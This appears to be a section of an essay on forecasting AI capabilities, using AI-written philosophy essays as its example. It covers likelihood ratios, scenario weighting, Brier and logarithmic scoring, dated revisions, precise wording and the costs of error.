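The same rule applies to failures. Suppose researchers give the best available model plenty of time, good prompts and several attempts, and experts reject everything it writes. If that result was 40% likely if AI will meet the target and 80% likely if it won't, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and a forecast of 30% falls to 18%. Now suppose someone types one sentence into a free chatbot and gets a bad essay. That might be 90% likely if AI will meet the target and 95% likely if it won't, which lowers the 30% forecast only to 29%.

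Whether a model fails a test can depend heavily on how much computing the testers allow. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many fields, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 12 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, which has very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million also added 12 points, though they used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, where a model grades medical answers against doctors' rubrics, a much larger budget added 0.3 points.

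Philosophy may be more like HealthBench in this respect, since it also has open-ended answers that a program can't mark right or wrong. Repeated attempts on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it wasn't, and nobody can give a model that kind of feedback on an essay about free will. Even the 9-point gain depends on someone picking out the right answer afterwards. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. So a small token budget may be a weaker reason to discount a bad philosophy essay than to discount a failed proof, but a bad prompt is still a good reason.

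Published failures also tend to involve weaker models than readers assume. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that tested language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine and law. The typical paper's models were about 10 points behind the best one available at the estimated time of testing, as measured by Epoch AI's index. That is somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was only 3.5 points among papers that gave their testing dates, so the larger figure may partly reflect errors in the estimated dates. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The study doesn't show that better models would have succeeded, but a forecaster who reads that "AI can't do" something should find out which model failed, and with what settings, before choosing a likelihood ratio.

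### Averaging over different futures

A forecaster who starts from a trend instead of a base rate has to allow for the trend breaking. The simplest way is to list a few ways the future could go, estimate the chance of success in each, and weight them by how likely they are. In a separate invented example:

| Future | Weight | Chance that AI meets the target | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trends continue | 0.5 | 70% | 35 points |
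| Other abilities improve, but little transfers to philosophy | 0.3 | 40% | 12 points |
| Progress stalls in general | 0.2 | 15% | 3 points |
| Total | 1.0 | | 50% |

Extending the trend alone would give 70%. The average is lower because it includes two futures in which the trend is a bad guide.

The difference is even clearer when we forecast a quantity. Suppose we are predicting how many of 100 AI essays the judges would publish, and we expect 70, 40 and 15 in the three futures, each with a standard deviation of 8. A line fitted to past scores would give a 95% range of about 54 to 86, but this assumes that past trends continue, which we consider only 50% likely. When we include all three futures, the result has about a 49% chance of falling in that range, and the standard deviation is 23, nearly three times as large as in any single future. A fitted line's error bars cover the scatter around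 the trend, but not the chance that developers change how they train models. In AI, such changes have often mattered more than the scatter.

The mixture's average of 50 essays is also misleading on its own, since none of the three futures makes a result near 50 especially likely. Publishing the whole table avoids this and lets readers who disagree with the weights substitute their own.

The weights are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that forecasters must allow for errors in their own assessments. They reply that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. That is true, but we can vary the weights to see how much they matter. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the forecast for the original target is 59%, and with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 it is 39%. A forecaster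 who finds both sets reasonable should say so. Leaving out the futures in which the trend breaks gives them a weight of zero, which is a much worse guess.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, so that we can compare forecasters. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 43% scores 0.32 if AI meets the target and 0.18 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

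The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>

The first part doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Some rules that seem natural lack this property. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a weather forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happens. If she thinks sun is 70% likely, cloud 20% and rain 10%, she earns an average of 0.54 by reporting honestly and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun. Pundits face a similar incentive when audiences remember only whether they were right.

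The other common proper rule, the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its penalty for misplaced certainty has no limit, so someone who gave AI a 0% chance of ever writing a publishable essay would, if it wrote one, receive an infinite penalty that no later forecasts could offset. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Metaculus uses logarithmic scores and Good Judgment Open uses Brier scores.

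We can learn almost nothing about a forecaster from one score, since a 43% forecast is compatible with either outcome. We need many forecasts, preferably ones that resolve soon. Someone predicting AI philosophy in 2028 could also predict whether the next major model will rate arguments as well as human experts, or whether philosophers will prefer its essays to its predecessor's. Such practice may be worthwhile, since Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores in geopolitical forecasting by 6% to 11%. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people who do well on short-range, precise questions may do badly on long-range, vague ones.

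### Dated revisions

A forecast should change when the evidence does, and readers should be able to see the old versions. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, reports that the community's forecast was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, two weeks before the invasion. Because the forecasts are dated, we can see that the forecasters were moving in the right direction but thought an invasion unlikely until quite late.

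It helps to decide in advance what evidence would change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for planners, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. For philosophy, one trigger might be a new generation of models that is much better at mathematics but no better at judging arguments. Suppose this result is 20% likely if past trends continue, 70% likely if little transfers to philosophy and 30% likely if progress stalls. Observing it would change the weights in the earlier table from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.27, 0.57 and 0.16, and the forecast would fall from 50% to 44%.

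Competent forecasters sometimes revise their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues mention that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate for human-level AI from around 2027 to around 2030, and they treat this as a healthy response to evidence. Because he had given approximate dates, the revision was far more informative than it would have been if he had only said "soon".

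### Wording

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. In writing, they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), who tell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, add that the report's author had expected people to read "a fair chance" as "not too good".

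Forecasts about AI often have the same fault:

> AI may soon be capable of serious philosophy, although significant challenges remain and progress could be slower than some expect.

No possible event would show this to be wrong. Adding another "potentially" would make it sound more careful without telling the reader anything about how likely success is. A better version, using the invented numbers from the two-essay example, would be:

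On December 5, 2026, I put the chance that an AI system passes the five-judge test by the end of 2028 at about 43%. I started at 30%, because developers reached roughly that share of comparable goals on time. Two well-received essays raised my estimate, but the same AI model wrote both, so I gave the second little weight. I assume companies will keep looking for ways to train models on open-ended questions. If next year's models judge arguments no better than today's, I will lower my estimate below 30%. I will review this forecast on July 1, 2027. It covers only philosophy, and I would need other evidence to predict AI's abilities in general.

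This version is hedged too, but each hedge gives specific information about the evidence, an assumption or the scope of the claim. It also follows much of the current advice on reporting AI tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" an ability, say what would show their conclusions to be false, and predict how well models will do in the near future. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) similarly recommends that reports with forecasts give their assumptions, uncertainty bounds and conditions for falsification.

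Events can falsify the reasons for a 43% forecast, even though a single outcome can't falsify the forecast itself. For example, if companies stopped trying to train models on open-ended questions, the forecaster should lower the estimate well before 2028.

### The costs of error

Some mistakes do more harm than others, and this should affect what people do but not the probability they report. Suppose a journal could spend 10 days now preparing to review AI-written essays, and would lose 40 days in 2029 if good ones arrived and it wasn't ready. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of good essays arriving is above 10/40, or 25%, so with a forecast of 43%, the editors should prepare.

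Now suppose a hospital is considering replacing its ethics committee with an AI system in 2029. It would gain 10 units if the system reasons well and lose 90 if it doesn't, so it should make the change only if it is more than 90% sure the system reasons well. If it accepts the same 43%, it should keep its committee, even if it thinks passing the test would prove the system's reasoning sound. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about a government official and a venture capitalist, who may agree on a forecast but weigh security risks and the benefits of innovation differently.

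The journal's editor and a philosopher who dislikes hype could each give the probability they actually believe, and argue separately that expecting too much of future systems would be much worse than expecting too little, or the reverse. If the editor inflated the chance to 80% so that colleagues would take the matter seriously, those who already allow for the harm of being unprepared would count it twice, and the hospital might take 80% as encouragement. The philosopher would do similar harm in the other direction by announcing 5%.

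### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Many people will object that nobody knows enough about AI philosophy to tell a 43% chance from a 35% chance, so giving a number only makes a guess look scientific. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong version of this objection to estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They describe subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers", and argue that there are no similar past events to count, no reliable theory to calculate from, and no way to measure anyone's skill at forecasting such a rare event. In one forecasting tournament, optimistic and pessimistic estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of at least 100 after months of discussion.

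These arguments are weaker for philosophy. Developers have reached or missed many earlier goals, so we have some basis for a base rate, even if people disagree about which goals are comparable. The test would be over in about two years, and the probability isn't tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that logarithmic scoring would need around a hundred million forecasts to show that someone who never gives a probability below 1% is worse than a perfect forecaster. That is a serious problem for estimates of one in a million but hardly matters for forecasts near 40%.

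Evidence also suggests that vagueness makes forecasts less accurate. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts about world politics and rounded each one to the middle of one of a few broad categories, as if the forecasters had used phrases instead of numbers. The table gives the average increase in Brier score, so higher numbers mean a greater loss of accuracy.

| Forecasters | Seven categories (official US intelligence scale) | Three categories | Two categories |
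|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31% |
| The best forecasters | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

The percentages for the best forecasters are so large partly because their original errors were tiny. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a real concern, but that in geopolitical forecasting vague phrases lose information from the most accurate people.

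The study doesn't settle how precise forecasts about AI philosophy should be. On average, people made the forecasts 76 days before the questions closed, and all the questions had clear answers. Precision might be less useful in forecasts two years ahead. The results also partly support the objectors, since sorting forecasts into seven well-defined categories reduced the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%. Rounding 43% to 40% would do little harm, though replacing it with "possible" might do a lot.

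Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Hickman, who defends numerical forecasts, imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a type of cyberattack at 1%. After the attack happens, this person raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. But an event with a 1% chance can multiply a probability by at most 100, so the new estimate should be no higher than one in ten thousand. If the person had used words instead, and gone from "negligible" to "worth worrying about", nobody could have noticed the error.

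A forecaster who still finds a single number too exact can give a range as well, such as 35% to 50%. But *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that classical scoring rules are designed for precise probabilities, so the forecaster should say which number within the range to score.
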